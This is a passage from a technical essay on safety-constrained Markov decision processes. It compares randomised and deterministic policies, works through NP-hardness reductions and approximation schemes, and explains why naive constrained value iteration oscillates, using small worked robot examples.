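*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) warns that discounting the cost but not the constraint can make the best policy change over time. The example confirms this, because all three rules that use a coin give the same result, −1.85, if we remove the discount. This agrees with a theorem in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes under Constraints* (Dufour and Piunovskiy, 2013). For undiscounted total costs, and under some technical conditions, if the linear programme has an optimal solution, then some memoryless randomised policy is optimal too.

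In *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, Main and Randour (2025) study the general case of choosing a deterministic strategy at random at the start. In their example, a commuter can cycle or try to catch a train during a strike, and wants a better than 90% chance of arriving within 40 time units and an average journey below 27. No deterministic strategy achieves both, even with memory. The commuter can achieve both by choosing at random, before setting out, between waiting for the train however long it takes and cycling after two failed attempts to catch it. Main and Randour prove that with d objectives, a random choice among at most d + 1 deterministic strategies can reproduce any achievable combination of expected results, provided every strategy has finite expectations. The strategies in the draw may need memory.

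### After the toss

The most serious objection to the coin concerns the moment after it lands. Suppose the agent in s1 tosses with probability 0.824 and gets L. The failure probability from s2 under this policy is 0.595, so its failure probability is now

0.7 + 0.3 × 0.595 = 0.879

which is above the limit of 0.85. After R it would be 0.717. The agent knows the result and could still play R, yet the policy tells it to take an action that breaks the limit.

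The usual reply is that the guarantee holds before the toss, so a passenger who boards before then faces the permitted risk. An agent can also exceed a limit it met at the start through bad luck in the environment, as happens when it moves from s2 to s1 under "always L".

We find this reply convincing when the limit applies only at the start, but much less so when it must hold in every state. If we record the coin's result as part of the state, the randomised policy becomes deterministic, and the state "s1, coin shows L" is unsafe. Whether the policy meets the limit in every state therefore depends on whether we include the coin's result in the state. Leaving it out is hard to justify if an engineer could read it from the machine's log.

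There is a compromise. If the agent plays L with probability 0.321, its failure probability in s1 is 0.714 before the toss, and after the toss it is at most

0.7 + 0.21 × 0.714 = 0.85

The limit now holds even when the coin shows L, because the agent will probably play R if it comes back. The value from s1 is −2.41, so this policy keeps a little under half of the gain from the coin.

The other objections are practical. Rozada, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs*, write that random actions are often prohibitive in safety-critical work. An investigator can find out that the coin showed L, but there is no other reason why the agent played L this time and R last time. Randomising also makes testing harder. If a policy takes a dangerous action with probability 1 in 1,000 on each visit to a state, then 1,000 test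 runs through that state will miss the action with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Engineers can reduce some of these drawbacks. They can store the random number generator's seed and replay any episode exactly. They can also list the states where the policy randomises and test each possible action there separately, which is quick if a single constraint leads to randomising in only one state. Neither measure helps another driver predict what the car will do next.

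Randomising suits large fleets better. El Chamie and Açıkmeşe design randomised policies with swarms of vehicles in mind. When many vehicles randomise independently, the share in any region stays close to the planned probability, so a limit on that probability also limits the actual crowding. A fleet can even avoid randomising. If an operator gives 878 of 1,000 vehicles the policy "always L" and the rest "always R", about 850 of those that start in s1 will fail, and every vehicle's choices are predictable. But each of the 878 vehicles is over the limit, and their passengers might reasonably object.

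### A coin in every state

Some researchers treat randomising as the right way to handle a chance constraint. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require that from every safe state the agent stay in the safe region for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − α. This is close to the Waterloo requirement but covers a limited time. In each state, their flipping-based policy tosses a biased coin to choose between two candidate actions. The candidates and the bias can differ between states.

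Randomising between two actions is enough. Each action available in a state can be plotted as a point, with its risk on the horizontal axis and its value on the vertical. A random choice among actions gives a weighted average of their points. For a given average risk, the best choice lies on the upper edge of the region these averages fill, and every point on that edge lies on a line segment between two of the action points.

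Shen and colleagues prove from this that a flipping-based policy is optimal, but their proof has a gap. It changes the action probabilities in one state and assumes that the limit still holds in all the others. This assumption fails for the robot policy that hurries at u and tosses a coin at m. Changing that policy to always hurry at m keeps the failure probability from m within the 5% limit, but the failure probability from u rises to 7.8%. So there may be no flipping-based policy that is optimal from every state.

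The claim about two actions still holds for the failure probability P. In any optimal policy for a given start, we can replace the action probabilities in one state with a random choice between two actions that has the same average risk and at least the same average value. This leaves the failure probability of every state unchanged and doesn't lower the value of any state.

Learning a separate mixing probability for each state is difficult, so Shen and colleagues train a series of deterministic policies under different risk limits, then choose two of them and mix them with one fixed probability. Mixing helps where the best deterministic reward, plotted against the allowed risk, is convex, because a straight line between two points on a convex curve lies above the curve. Mixing gains nothing where the curve is concave.

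The calculation averages the risks of the two policies, which is correct if the agent draws a policy once and keeps it for the whole episode. The published algorithm instead draws again at every step. In the two-state example, drawing "always L" once with probability 0.879 gives a failure probability of 0.85 from s1, while drawing again at every visit with the same probability gives 0.862, which exceeds the limit.

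In one experiment, Shen and colleagues steered a point past dangerous regions towards a goal. With violations in 17% of runs, the deterministic policy always took a detour and earned an average reward of 0.87. The flipping-based policy sometimes cut through the middle and otherwise took a more cautious detour, earning an average of 1.83. The advantage disappeared at a violation rate of about 22%, where the deterministic policy could take the short cut every time.

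They also tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, by adding it to existing learning algorithms. The reward rose only in the ranges where the original curve bent upwards. Those tests limited the expected cost, so they are weaker evidence about chance constraints.

### When a deterministic policy loses nothing

Randomising gains nothing when a deterministic policy already lies on the upper edge at the chosen limit. In the two-state example, starting from s1, this happens at a limit of 0.588 and at all limits from 0.886 upwards. Randomising also gains nothing at a limit of zero, as Shen and colleagues prove for their constraint. An average of failure probabilities can be zero only if each of them is zero, so a randomised policy can mix only completely safe actions, and the agent does at least as well by always taking the best of those.

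Cordiano and colleagues let the policy depend on the time elapsed and add a penalty for failure that rises while the policy is too risky. They claim more broadly that, under certain continuity conditions, this process ends in a deterministic policy that is both optimal and within the limit. But their proof assumes that the failure probabilities of successive policies converge, and in the two-state example they need not. Near the right penalty, the best policy jumps between playing L on the first visit only, with a failure probability of 0.824, and playing it on the first two visits, with a failure probability of 0.873. The optimal value of −1.736 lies between the values of these two policies, and only a randomised policy can reach it.

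Continuous state spaces offer a better-founded exception. An MDP is atomless if no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next one. In *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) prove that every policy in such an MDP has a deterministic, memoryless counterpart with the same expected total rewards and costs. Rozada and colleagues consider the condition mild, since physical systems usually have random disturbances such as Gaussian noise. They use the result to justify searching only among deterministic policies.

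A deterministic policy can do this by using the exact state in place of the coin. Suppose we stretch s1 into a strip one metre long, and the agent arrives at a uniformly random point on it each time. It plays L if it lands in the first 82.4 centimetres and R otherwise. Averaged over the strip, the failure probability is 0.85 and the value is −1.765, as with the coin.

The theorem holds for one fixed starting distribution, and that restriction matters on the strip. Every point in the first 82.4 centimetres is now a separate state with a failure probability of 0.879, so the policy meets the limit of 0.85 on average but exceeds it across most of the strip. If every point must meet the limit, the agent can play L on at most 32.1 centimetres, and the average value drops to −2.41. Requiring the limit to hold after the toss lowers the value by the same amount.

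## How hard is it to compute a deterministic constrained policy?

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers are quick to check. A method is fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists, so we should expect NP-hard problems to take extremely long to solve on at least some large inputs.

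If the policy can randomise, the constrained problem is a linear programme, which a computer can solve in polynomial time, but if the policy must be deterministic, the problem is NP-hard. Suppose our delivery robot leaves a depot and has to cross one of four roads, each with probability 1/4. At each road it can hurry or wait.

| Road | Risk from hurrying | Minutes saved by hurrying |
|---|---|---|
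| A | 3% | 7 |
| B | 2% | 4 |
| C | 2% | 4 |
| D | 4% | 5 |

If the limit at the depot is 1%, the risks of the roads where the robot hurries may add up to at most 4 percentage points. Road A saves the most minutes per point of risk, but if the robot hurries there, it can't hurry on any other road without exceeding the limit. It saves more time by hurrying at B and C, 8 / 4 = 2 minutes on average instead of 1.75. This is the knapsack problem, an NP-hard problem in which we pick the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. With 50 roads there are about 10¹⁵ sets to choose from. The problem becomes easy again if the robot can flip a coin, because it can then hurry at A always and at B half the time, which uses exactly 4 points and saves 2.25 minutes on average.

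### Tours through a network

The classic proof uses another NP-hard puzzle, deciding whether a network has a Hamiltonian cycle, which is a tour that visits every node exactly once and returns to its start. *Constrained Discounted Markov Decision Processes and Hamiltonian Cycles* (Feinberg, 2000) showed that this puzzle is a special case of finding the best deterministic policy under constraints. *Hamiltonian cycles and subsets of discounted occupational measures* (Eshragh, Filar and colleagues, 2018) gives the full construction.

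Each node becomes a state and each outgoing link an action, which takes the agent along that link with certainty. A memoryless deterministic policy picks one link at every node. An agent that starts at node 1 therefore either returns after k steps, having visited k different nodes, and repeats the loop forever, or gets caught in a loop elsewhere and never returns. With a discount factor β, the number of visits to node 1 is

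1 + βᵏ + β²ᵏ + … = 1 / (1 − βᵏ)

For a network of five nodes and β = 0.95, this gives:

| Agent returns to node 1 after | Discounted visits to node 1 |
|---|---|
| 2 steps | 10.26 |
| 3 steps | 7.01 |
| 4 steps | 5.39 |
| 5 steps (Hamiltonian cycle) | 4.42 |
| Never | 1 |

Feinberg's constraint requires the discounted visits to equal 1 / (1 − βⁿ) for a network of n nodes, which is 4.42 here. Only a Hamiltonian cycle gives that number, so finding a deterministic policy that meets the constraint also finds a Hamiltonian cycle.

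A single upper limit is enough to make the problem hard if the agent earns a reward of 1 for each visit to node 1. Under a limit of 4.42 visits, the best deterministic policy earns 4.42 if the network has a Hamiltonian cycle and at most 1 otherwise. Moving β closer to 1 makes this gap arbitrarily large. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best value achievable by a memoryless deterministic policy.

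Randomising defeats the construction. In the five-node example of Eshragh and colleagues, the agent can go from node 1 to node 4 with probability β² = 0.9025 and return through node 5, a loop of three steps. Otherwise it goes to node 2 and shuttles between nodes 2 and 3 forever. Its discounted visits to node 1 are

1 / (1 − β² × β³) = 1 / (1 − β⁵) = 4.42

without any loop through all five nodes. A linear programme can return this policy as readily as a real tour.

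It also fails if the agent has memory. On the same network, an agent that counts its steps can visit node 1 at steps 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, then shuttle between nodes 2 and 3 and return at step 24. This gives 4.41 discounted visits, and a few later returns can bring the total arbitrarily close to 4.42. The knapsack argument still applies, because the robot reaches each road only once and memory doesn't help it.

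We can adapt Feinberg's construction to the failure probability. Suppose each visit to node 1 has a 1% chance of causing a failure, and each step has a 5% chance of ending the episode harmlessly. The failure probability from node 1 is then 4.3% if the agent repeatedly tours all five nodes, at least 5.2% if it repeats any shorter loop, and 1% if it never returns. Under a limit of 4.5%, an agent rewarded for visiting node 1 has to find the tour, as in the original construction.

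### One action per state as a yes-or-no variable

A proposed deterministic policy is easy to check by solving two systems of linear equations, one for the policy's value and one for its failure probability, each with one equation per state. Deciding whether some deterministic policy within the limit earns at least a given amount is therefore in NP. A problem that is both in NP and NP-hard is NP-complete. Dolgov and Durfee show that their resource problem, with its truck and forklift, is also NP-complete.

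They solve it as a mixed-integer programme, which is a linear programme in which some variables must be whole numbers. McMahan credits a 2005 paper by the same two researchers with doing this for deterministic policies in constrained MDPs. The idea is to add a variable d(s, a) that is 1 if the policy takes action a in state s and 0 otherwise. Two conditions link these variables to the occupancy measure μ:

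Σ d(s, a) = 1 in every state, summing over its actions
μ(s, a) ≤ M × d(s, a)

M is any number at least as large as the expected number of visits to a state. If d(s, a) is 0, the agent can never take a in s. Only one d per state is 1, so only one action remains in each state.

In the two-state example, the agent visits s1 at most 1.96 times on average, so we can set M = 2. We keep the earlier linear programme, where x and y count how often the agent plays L and R in s1, and add

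x ≤ 2d, y ≤ 2(1 − d), d = 0 or 1

If d = 1, the agent always plays L and its failure probability is 0.886, above the limit of 0.85. So d must be 0, which means the agent always plays R and episodes last 3.33 steps. If d could be a fraction, the solution would again be the coin, with episodes of 1.85 steps.

Solvers use that last fact. They first let every d be a fraction, which gives a quick bound on how good any deterministic policy can be. Then they fix one d at a time, creating one branch where it is 0 and another where it is 1. They compute a new bound for each branch and drop any that breaks the limit or cannot beat the best policy found so far. In the worst case they still have to examine a huge number of branches, since 100 states with two actions each allow 2¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10³⁰, but often they need far fewer. Dolgov and Durfee report solving resource problems in minutes where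 a straightforward method would have had to list up to 2¹⁰⁰ bundles of resources.

The same variables solve a difficulty peculiar to the Waterloo problem, in which the value has a discount and the failure probability has none. Each needs its own occupancy measure, and the d variables force both measures to describe the same policy. They also let us impose the limit in every state. We add a variable P(s) between 0 and θ for each state that is not a failure state, and require for every action that

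P(s) ≥ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × P(s′) − (1 − d(s, a))

The last term is zero for the chosen action, and the inequality forces P(s) to be at least the true failure probability. The right-hand side is at most zero for every other action, so the inequality has no effect. The programme has no solution if some state is hopeless, so a designer would have to exempt such states from the limit.

All of this assumes that we know the transition probabilities and rewards. Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024), in *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, study the case where a limited number of these values may turn out worse than expected and the agent wants the policy with the best worst case. Finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with two time periods and a single reward that may drop, although earlier work had shown that the best randomised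 policy is easy to find when only rewards are uncertain. When transition probabilities are uncertain, no mixed-integer programme of reasonable size can express the problem, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves, with another argument about Hamiltonian cycles, that even checking one fixed policy can be NP-hard in such models.

### When even finding a safe policy is hard

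So far, the difficulty has been finding the best policy that keeps the failure probability P within the limit θ. Finding any such policy is easy, because we can minimise P alone and check whether the minimum is within θ.

This shortcut fails for a chance constraint on an accumulated cost, such as the electric car's battery charge. Finding even one feasible deterministic policy under such a constraint is NP-hard, and McMahan attributes the proof to a 2011 paper by Xu and Mannor.

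We can see the reason in another version of the knapsack problem. Suppose that the car passes a row of possible detours. Each detour uses some charge and has a small chance of leading to a free charger, where the trip ends safely. A car that finds no charger gets home with probability 1/2 if the detours have not drained its battery, and otherwise never. If E is the probability of finding a charger on detours that fit the battery, the car succeeds with probability

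E + (1 − E) / 2 = 1/2 + E / 2

To find out whether any policy succeeds often enough, we have to find the set of detours with the highest E among the sets that the battery has enough charge for. Each detour's weight is the charge it uses, and its value is the chance of a charger there.

Randomising the policy doesn't help here. A randomised policy's probability of running out is an average over deterministic policies, so at least one of them is no more likely to run out. Consistent with this, McMahan (2025) finds in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the problem remains hard for randomised policies under every type of constraint considered except limits on expected cost.

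### Trading a little reward for a fast answer

McMahan's 2024 paper gives a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for deterministic policies. For any error ε the user chooses, the scheme returns a policy within ε of the best, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem and with 1/ε. It assumes known probabilities, one starting state and a fixed number of steps H. Earlier schemes covered only special cases. *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs* (2022), for instance, requires "local" transitions.

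The scheme minimises cost subject to a demand v, the least value the agent must achieve from here on, instead of maximising value under a limit on cost. The algorithm fills in a table with the lowest cost for every combination of time, state and demand. In the robot example, with the discount left out, the robot crosses road u and then road m. Hurrying takes one minute, and waiting takes ten minutes at u and two at m.

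| Demand at u | Lowest failure probability | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| −12 or less | 0 | Wait at both |
| Above −12, up to −2.92 | 0.04 | Hurry at u, wait at m |
| Above −2.92, up to −1.96 | 0.078 | Hurry at both |
| Above −1.96 | Impossible | None |

(For demands of −11 or less, waiting at u and hurrying at m has the same risk as the plan in the second row.) Under a limit of 5%, the best value is −2.92, the highest demand the robot can meet.

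To fill in the table one step at a time, the algorithm makes each action carry a promise. The agent picks an action a and a demand v(s′) for each possible next state s′, such that

r(s, a) + Σ T(s′ | s, a) × v(s′) ≥ v

Suppose the demand at u is −3. If the robot hurries, it spends one minute there and reaches m with probability 0.96. The value at m must therefore be at least −2 / 0.96 ≈ −2.08. Waiting at m gives −2, which meets this requirement without risk.

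An action with many possible next states requires a list of promises, one for each state, and choosing the best list is a knapsack problem. With ten next states and 100 possible promises for each, there are 10²⁰ lists. The algorithm avoids checking them all by going through the next states one at a time and recording only the sum of the promises so far. If two partial lists have the same sum, the same choices remain for both, so the algorithm keeps the one with the lower cost.

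The number of different demands can still be enormous. By McMahan's bound, an MDP with two states, two actions and five steps may have up to 2³¹ different values, about two billion. The algorithm therefore rounds all demands and partial sums down to multiples of a small unit

δ = ε / (H(S + 1) + 1)

where S is the number of states. In each step the agent can lose up to S units from rounding the partial sums, once per next state, and one more from rounding the promises. That makes H(S + 1) units over H steps. Rounding the initial demand costs one more, so the total loss is at most ε. With ten steps, 20 states and an acceptable loss of one minute, the unit is 1/211 of a minute, or about 0.3 seconds.

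This is also why the scheme tracks demands for value. Rounding a demand down makes it slightly easier to meet, so rounding errors reduce the reward but never push the cost over the limit. If no entry in the table is within the limit, the problem has no solution.

The running time is at most proportional to

H⁷ × S⁵ × A × r³ / ε³

where A is the number of actions and r the largest absolute reward in one step. A refinement brings this down to H⁵ × S⁴ × A × r² / ε², so halving the error takes about four times as long. These bounds require that r not be astronomically large. For non-negative rewards, a second version rounds to powers of a number instead of multiples and guarantees a fraction 1 − ε of the best value.

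McMahan proves the result for every cost that is "time-space recursive". This means that we can compute the cost from one step ahead and, within that step, by combining the next states one after another. Three common constraints qualify:

- limits on expected cost, where costs combine by weighted addition
- almost-sure limits, which every possible episode must meet at its end, and where costs combine by taking the maximum
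- anytime limits, which every possible episode must meet at each step.

The scheme covers limits on the failure probability, because that probability is an expected cost. It does not cover chance constraints on accumulated cost or several constraints at once. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2023) had found that computing even an approximately optimal policy under anytime limits is NP-hard in general. The newer scheme avoids this hardness by allowing only one constraint and restricting the rewards.

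The resulting policy is deterministic but has memory, because the agent remembers its current promise and may act differently on two visits to the same state. In the two-state example, with θ = 0.85 applied only at the start, the best deterministic policy with memory plays L, R, L, R, R on its first five visits to s1 and L from then on. Its failure probability is 0.849 and its value is −1.751, compared with −2.985 for "always R" and −1.736 for the best randomized policy. Memory therefore recovers almost all the value lost by ruling out randomization. From the sixth visit on, however, the agent's failure probability is 0.886, which is above the limit.

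### Chance constraints on accumulated cost

McMahan's 2025 paper adds these constraints. Since even finding a feasible policy is NP-hard, the algorithm has to bend the limit a little. It returns a policy that earns at least as much as the best feasible one, but if the original constraint allowed a cost above B with probability δ, the new guarantee is

probability of a cost above B + ε is at most δ + ε

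The agent now carries a budget instead of a demand and divides it among the possible next states, much as in Chow and Pavone's remedy, so rounding affects the constraint but not the reward. For chance constraints, the state must also record the cost so far. McMahan describes this as the first polynomial-time algorithm for chance constraints with any guarantee.

The algorithm is mainly a theoretical result. With the larger number of states, McMahan's bound on the running time grows with H¹⁹ and 1/ε⁹. For a failure limit of 0.1%, an ε of 0.01 would make the guarantee meaningless, and an ε of 0.0001 makes 1/ε⁹ equal to 10³⁶. These are upper bounds and a good implementation may be much faster, but the algorithm is still unlikely to be practical on a car.

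### One start, every state, and no memory

Whether the constrained problem is NP-hard, as people often say, depends on where the limit applies and whether the policy may have memory. The table covers limits on the failure probability. In the last two rows, the goal is to maximise the value from one starting state.

| Task | Memoryless deterministic policy | Deterministic policy with memory |
|---|---|---|
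| Find any policy within the limit | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Find the best, with the limit at the start only | NP-hard, even to approximate | NP-hard, but McMahan's scheme approximates it |
| Find the best, with the limit in every state | NP-hard, even to approximate | NP-hard, but a variant of the scheme approximates it |

The published theorems deal with a single start. Chang (2023) points out in *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* that Feinberg's proof assumes a fixed starting distribution. The entries in the last row are our own extensions of the arguments above.

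For memoryless policies, the network that we adapted to the failure probability also works when the limit must hold at every node. An agent that starts at another node may stop before it reaches node 1, so its failure probability is lower. A tour that meets the limit at node 1 therefore meets it at every node.

If the 1% limit in the four-road example also applied at each road, the robot could not hurry anywhere and the problem would be trivial. Suppose instead that the limit is 5% everywhere and the robot faces an unavoidable 4.04% risk as it leaves the depot. Hurrying is then within the limit at every road, and the depot's limit again leaves 4 percentage points to share among the roads. Choosing where to hurry is again the knapsack problem, with or without memory.

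McMahan's scheme can handle a limit in every state if we treat any failure probability above θ as infinite while filling in the table. The agent then never makes a promise that would take it over the limit later, and this way of combining costs still satisfies the "time-space recursive" condition. The scheme also avoids the conflict between starting points. A robot that starts at m has a demand of −1 and hurries, while one that arrives from u has a demand of −2 and waits. Both get the best value available to them, but an engineer now needs to know the promise a robot carries to look up its action at m.

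McMahan's 2025 paper proves that even approximate feasibility is NP-hard when the number of constraints grows with the problem. This does not rule out a limit in every state, because the proof allows the constraints to use unrelated costs. Here all the limits concern the same failure probability, measured from different states, and a single policy minimises that probability from every state.

The Waterloo requirements do not involve maximising the value from any particular start. With the narrow definition of a permitted action, the safest policy meets them and we can compute it in polynomial time. With the wider definition there may be no solution, and we can't tell from these results how hard it is to determine whether one exists.

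Chang offers a practical compromise for memoryless policies. We start from a policy whose expected cost is acceptable in every state, and permit actions by the narrow definition, with cost in place of the failure probability. Any policy that uses only permitted actions then has an expected cost no higher than the original policy's in every state. Finding the best such policy is therefore an ordinary unconstrained problem, and a single policy is optimal from every state. Chang works with discounted costs, but the argument also holds for the failure probability when episodes always end.

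The result depends heavily on the starting policy. For the robot with two roads, if we start from "hurry at u, wait at m", the method returns the same policy, with a discounted cost of 2.82 from u. If we start from "wait at u, hurry at m", hurrying at u would raise the failure probability there from 0.04 to 0.078, so the method rules it out and the cost stays at 10.95.

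## Why do standard value-based methods oscillate?

Most engineers would try a value-based method before these schemes because it is simpler. It learns a value for each action in each state and picks the action with the best value. The natural way to add a safety limit is to learn each action's failure probability as well, and to ignore actions whose probability exceeds the limit. In the two-state example, this method can switch between two policies forever.

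### The obvious algorithm

Let P(s, a) be the failure probability of taking action a once in state s and following the current policy afterwards, just as Q(s, a) is the value of doing so. In every state, the algorithm discards the actions with P(s, a) > θ and picks the one with the highest Q from the rest. If none are left, it picks the action with the lowest P. This gives a new policy π′, and the algorithm updates both numbers to match it:

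Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) × Q(s′, π′(s′))
P′(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × P(s′, π′(s′))

These steps together form a Bellman operator, and Lee and colleagues call its repeated application naive value iteration. The aim is to reach a fixed point, where applying the operator again changes nothing.

Without the filter, each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error in Q by at most γ, so the estimates approach the one correct answer from any start. With the filter, a tiny change in P(s, a) can push an action over the limit, and then the estimates for other states jump too.

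### What happens at θ = 0.85

To exclude estimation errors, Lee and colleagues trace policy iteration, which computes Q and P exactly for the current policy before changing it. Suppose it starts with "always R". As we saw earlier, taking L once in s1 is then within the limit, at 0.824, and has the higher value, so the algorithm adopts "always L". But the agent now plays L again whenever it returns from s2, which raises the figure for L to 0.886, over the limit. The algorithm therefore goes back to R, which is within the limit at 0.734. Under "always R", the figure for L is 0.824 again, so the algorithm switches back to L and the cycle repeats.

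| Round | Current policy | P(s1, L) | P(s1, R) | Next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always R | 0.824, allowed | 0.588, allowed | Always L |
| 2 | Always L | 0.886, rejected | 0.734, allowed | Always R |
| 3 | Always R | 0.824, allowed | 0.588, allowed | Always L |

There are only two deterministic policies, and the operator maps each to the other, so it has no fixed point here. Running it longer or starting it from a different point cannot make it converge.

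For a general p between 0.5 and 1, L has a failure probability of 2p / (1 + p) when the agent plays it once and then R, and p / (1 − p(1 − p)) when the agent always plays it. The algorithm oscillates whenever

2p / (1 + p) ≤ θ < p / (1 − p(1 − p))

At p = 0.7, the algorithm oscillates for thresholds from 0.824 up to 0.886. It settles on "always R" below this interval and on "always L" from 0.886 upwards. The interval is never wider than about 0.066 in this example, and it vanishes at p = 0.5 and p = 1.

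Like policy iteration, naive value iteration oscillates. By our calculation, its estimate of L's failure probability eventually keeps moving among five values between 0.837 and 0.878, and the policy plays L whenever the estimate is below 0.85. A designer who stops the program while the policy plays L gets "always L" with a reported failure probability of 0.84 or 0.85, but the true probability is 0.886.

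### A correct number for a different policy

Lee and colleagues call 0.886 the "true" probability for L and 0.824 the "estimated" one. "Estimated" is a little misleading, because 0.824 is the exact probability for an agent that plays L on its first visit to s1 and R on every later visit, so more data would not change it. The mistake is to choose L for every visit based on a probability that was calculated for L on the first visit only.

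Each further visit on which the agent plays L adds some risk:

| Visits to s1 on which the agent plays L before changing to R | Failure probability from s1 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.588 |
| 1 | 0.824 |
| 2 | 0.873 |
| 3 | 0.883 |
| All | 0.886 |

The limit of 0.85 falls between the second and third rows. An agent that remembered whether it had already visited s1 could play L once and stay within the limit, but a memoryless policy cannot.

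We can work out the size of the error when the algorithm changes the action in just one state. Let d be the probability that the agent comes back to that state after taking the new action. Then the true failure probability of the new policy exceeds the tested one by

d × (new failure probability − old failure probability)

For L, this is 0.21 × (0.886 − 0.588) = 0.063, which is the width of the interval. When the new action raises the risk, the test always underestimates the increase.

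In the two-state example d is small, so the interval is narrow. In other cases it can cover almost every limit a designer might choose. Suppose a patrol robot can take a shortcut on each lap, with a 0.1% chance of falling down some stairs, and that its shift ends after each lap with probability 1%. Taking the shortcut once has a failure probability of 0.1%. Taking it on every lap has one of

0.001 / (1 − 0.999 × 0.99) = 0.091

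or 9.1%. Under a limit of 1%, the algorithm allows the shortcut and then finds that it fails the test. The safe route fails the test as well, at 9.0%, because the test assumes that the robot will go back to the shortcut on the next lap. With no action left, the algorithm falls back on the least unsafe one, the safe route, and the cycle begins again.

The oscillation cannot happen if the agent can never return to a state. The last decision settles first because no later decision can change, then the one before it settles, and so on. The delivery robot that crosses road u and then road m is an example.

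### Pareto optimality does not give a fixed point

"Always R" is Pareto optimal in both states and meets the "least unsafe" requirement, but the algorithm doesn't stay there, because the two conditions compare an action's risk with different numbers.

In a safe state, Pareto optimality uses the narrow definition of a permitted action, which compares the action's failure probability with the policy's own (0.588). The operator uses the wider definition, which compares it with θ (0.85). L has a failure probability of 0.824, so it is permitted only under the wider definition. It therefore doesn't affect the policy's Pareto optimality, but it can make the operator oscillate. In their slides, Lee and colleagues conclude that the operator needs a more conservative set of allowed actions.

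An action that passes the narrow test still passes after the policy adopts it, for the same reason that Chang's method never raises the expected cost.

Convergence does not guarantee a Pareto optimal policy either. Suppose the delivery robot starts by waiting at both roads, under a limit of 5%. Hurrying at either road alone has a risk of 4%, so the algorithm allows both and the robot hurries twice, with a failure probability of 7.8% from u. In the next round, the algorithm rejects hurrying at u but still allows it at m. The resulting policy, waiting at u and hurrying at m, is a fixed point, but we found earlier that it is not Pareto optimal at u. An engineer therefore still has to check the policy after the values converge.

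### Why the oscillation can look like noise

Lee and colleagues report that suitable hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) can make the instability look like ordinary randomness. They expect it to be even harder to notice with function approximation, where a neural network or similar model replaces the table of numbers and people are less surprised by a failure to converge. They give no measurements for either claim, but the two-state example supports the first.

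A learning program moves its estimates only part of the way towards each new observation, and the learning rate sets how far. If the rate is small, the policy can flip many times before the estimates change much, so they respond to its average behaviour. While the agent plays L, the failure probability from s2 creeps up and takes the estimate for L with it. Once the estimate passes 0.85, the agent switches to R and both fall again. The estimate for L therefore settles close to 0.85, which requires a failure probability of 0.5 from s2. Playing L a fraction f of the time gives that when

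0.7 × (0.85 × f + 0.65 × (1 − f)) = 0.5

so f = 0.321. This is the same coin as the one that keeps the agent within the limit even after the toss. The program has in effect found a randomised policy, but it reports a deterministic one.

No deterministic policy has a failure probability of 0.85 from s1, but on a chart this looks like successful learning because the estimates are nearly flat, with a small ripple that shrinks as the learning rate does. If the designer saves the policy while it plays L, its true failure probability is 0.886. Saving it while it plays R lowers that probability to 0.588, but the agent gives up reward.

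Geibel and Wysotzki had seen something similar much earlier and warned about oscillation. Their own method still converged in the grid experiment, which they attributed to a learning rate that tends to zero.

Their method, however, scores each action by ξQ − P instead of filtering actions. The weight ξ sets how much value counts against risk, and the method stops raising it once some state's risk passes the threshold θ. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* (Geibel, 2001) also adjusts a weight. Since θ plays no part in choosing actions, the loop between L and R does not arise. For weights between about 0.195 and 0.207, the two-state example has two fixed points under this score instead of none, and policy iteration keeps whichever policy it starts with.

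### Filtering inside the update

*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) contains the earlier method closest to the naive operator. Q-learning is a standard method that learns Q from experience, and other researchers had made it safer by masking unsafe actions only when the finished policy runs. The paper shows how this fails in an example where one branch returns 3 through an unsafe state or 1 by a safe route, and another branch safely returns 2. Ordinary Q-learning picks the first branch to get the 3, but the mask then blocks the unsafe route and the agent gets 1. If the update also leaves out unsafe actions, the agent learns that the first branch is worth only 1 and chooses the second branch, which returns 2.

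This is a good reason to put the filter inside the update. Doing so doesn't cause oscillation when safety depends only on the next action, because the set of allowed actions never changes. But Kalweit and colleagues also allow constraints on what the current policy will do over the next several steps. Under these constraints, the set of allowed actions changes with the policy, which brings back the loop.

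There is a gap in the proof that policy iteration with such constraints converges to the best deterministic policy. The first line assumes that the current policy is worth no more than the best allowed action. That holds only if the policy's own action is still allowed, but the proof shows only that the action was allowed under the previous policy. In the two-state example at θ = 0.85, "always L" is worth −1.585 from s1, but the only action still allowed is R, which is worth −2.366.

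The proof allows only actions with zero expected violations. The step is sound when the limit is zero and the constraint covers the entire future, because an allowed action then leads only to states from which the old policy never fails, and allowed actions in those states also lead only to such states. This argument does not hold when the limit is positive.

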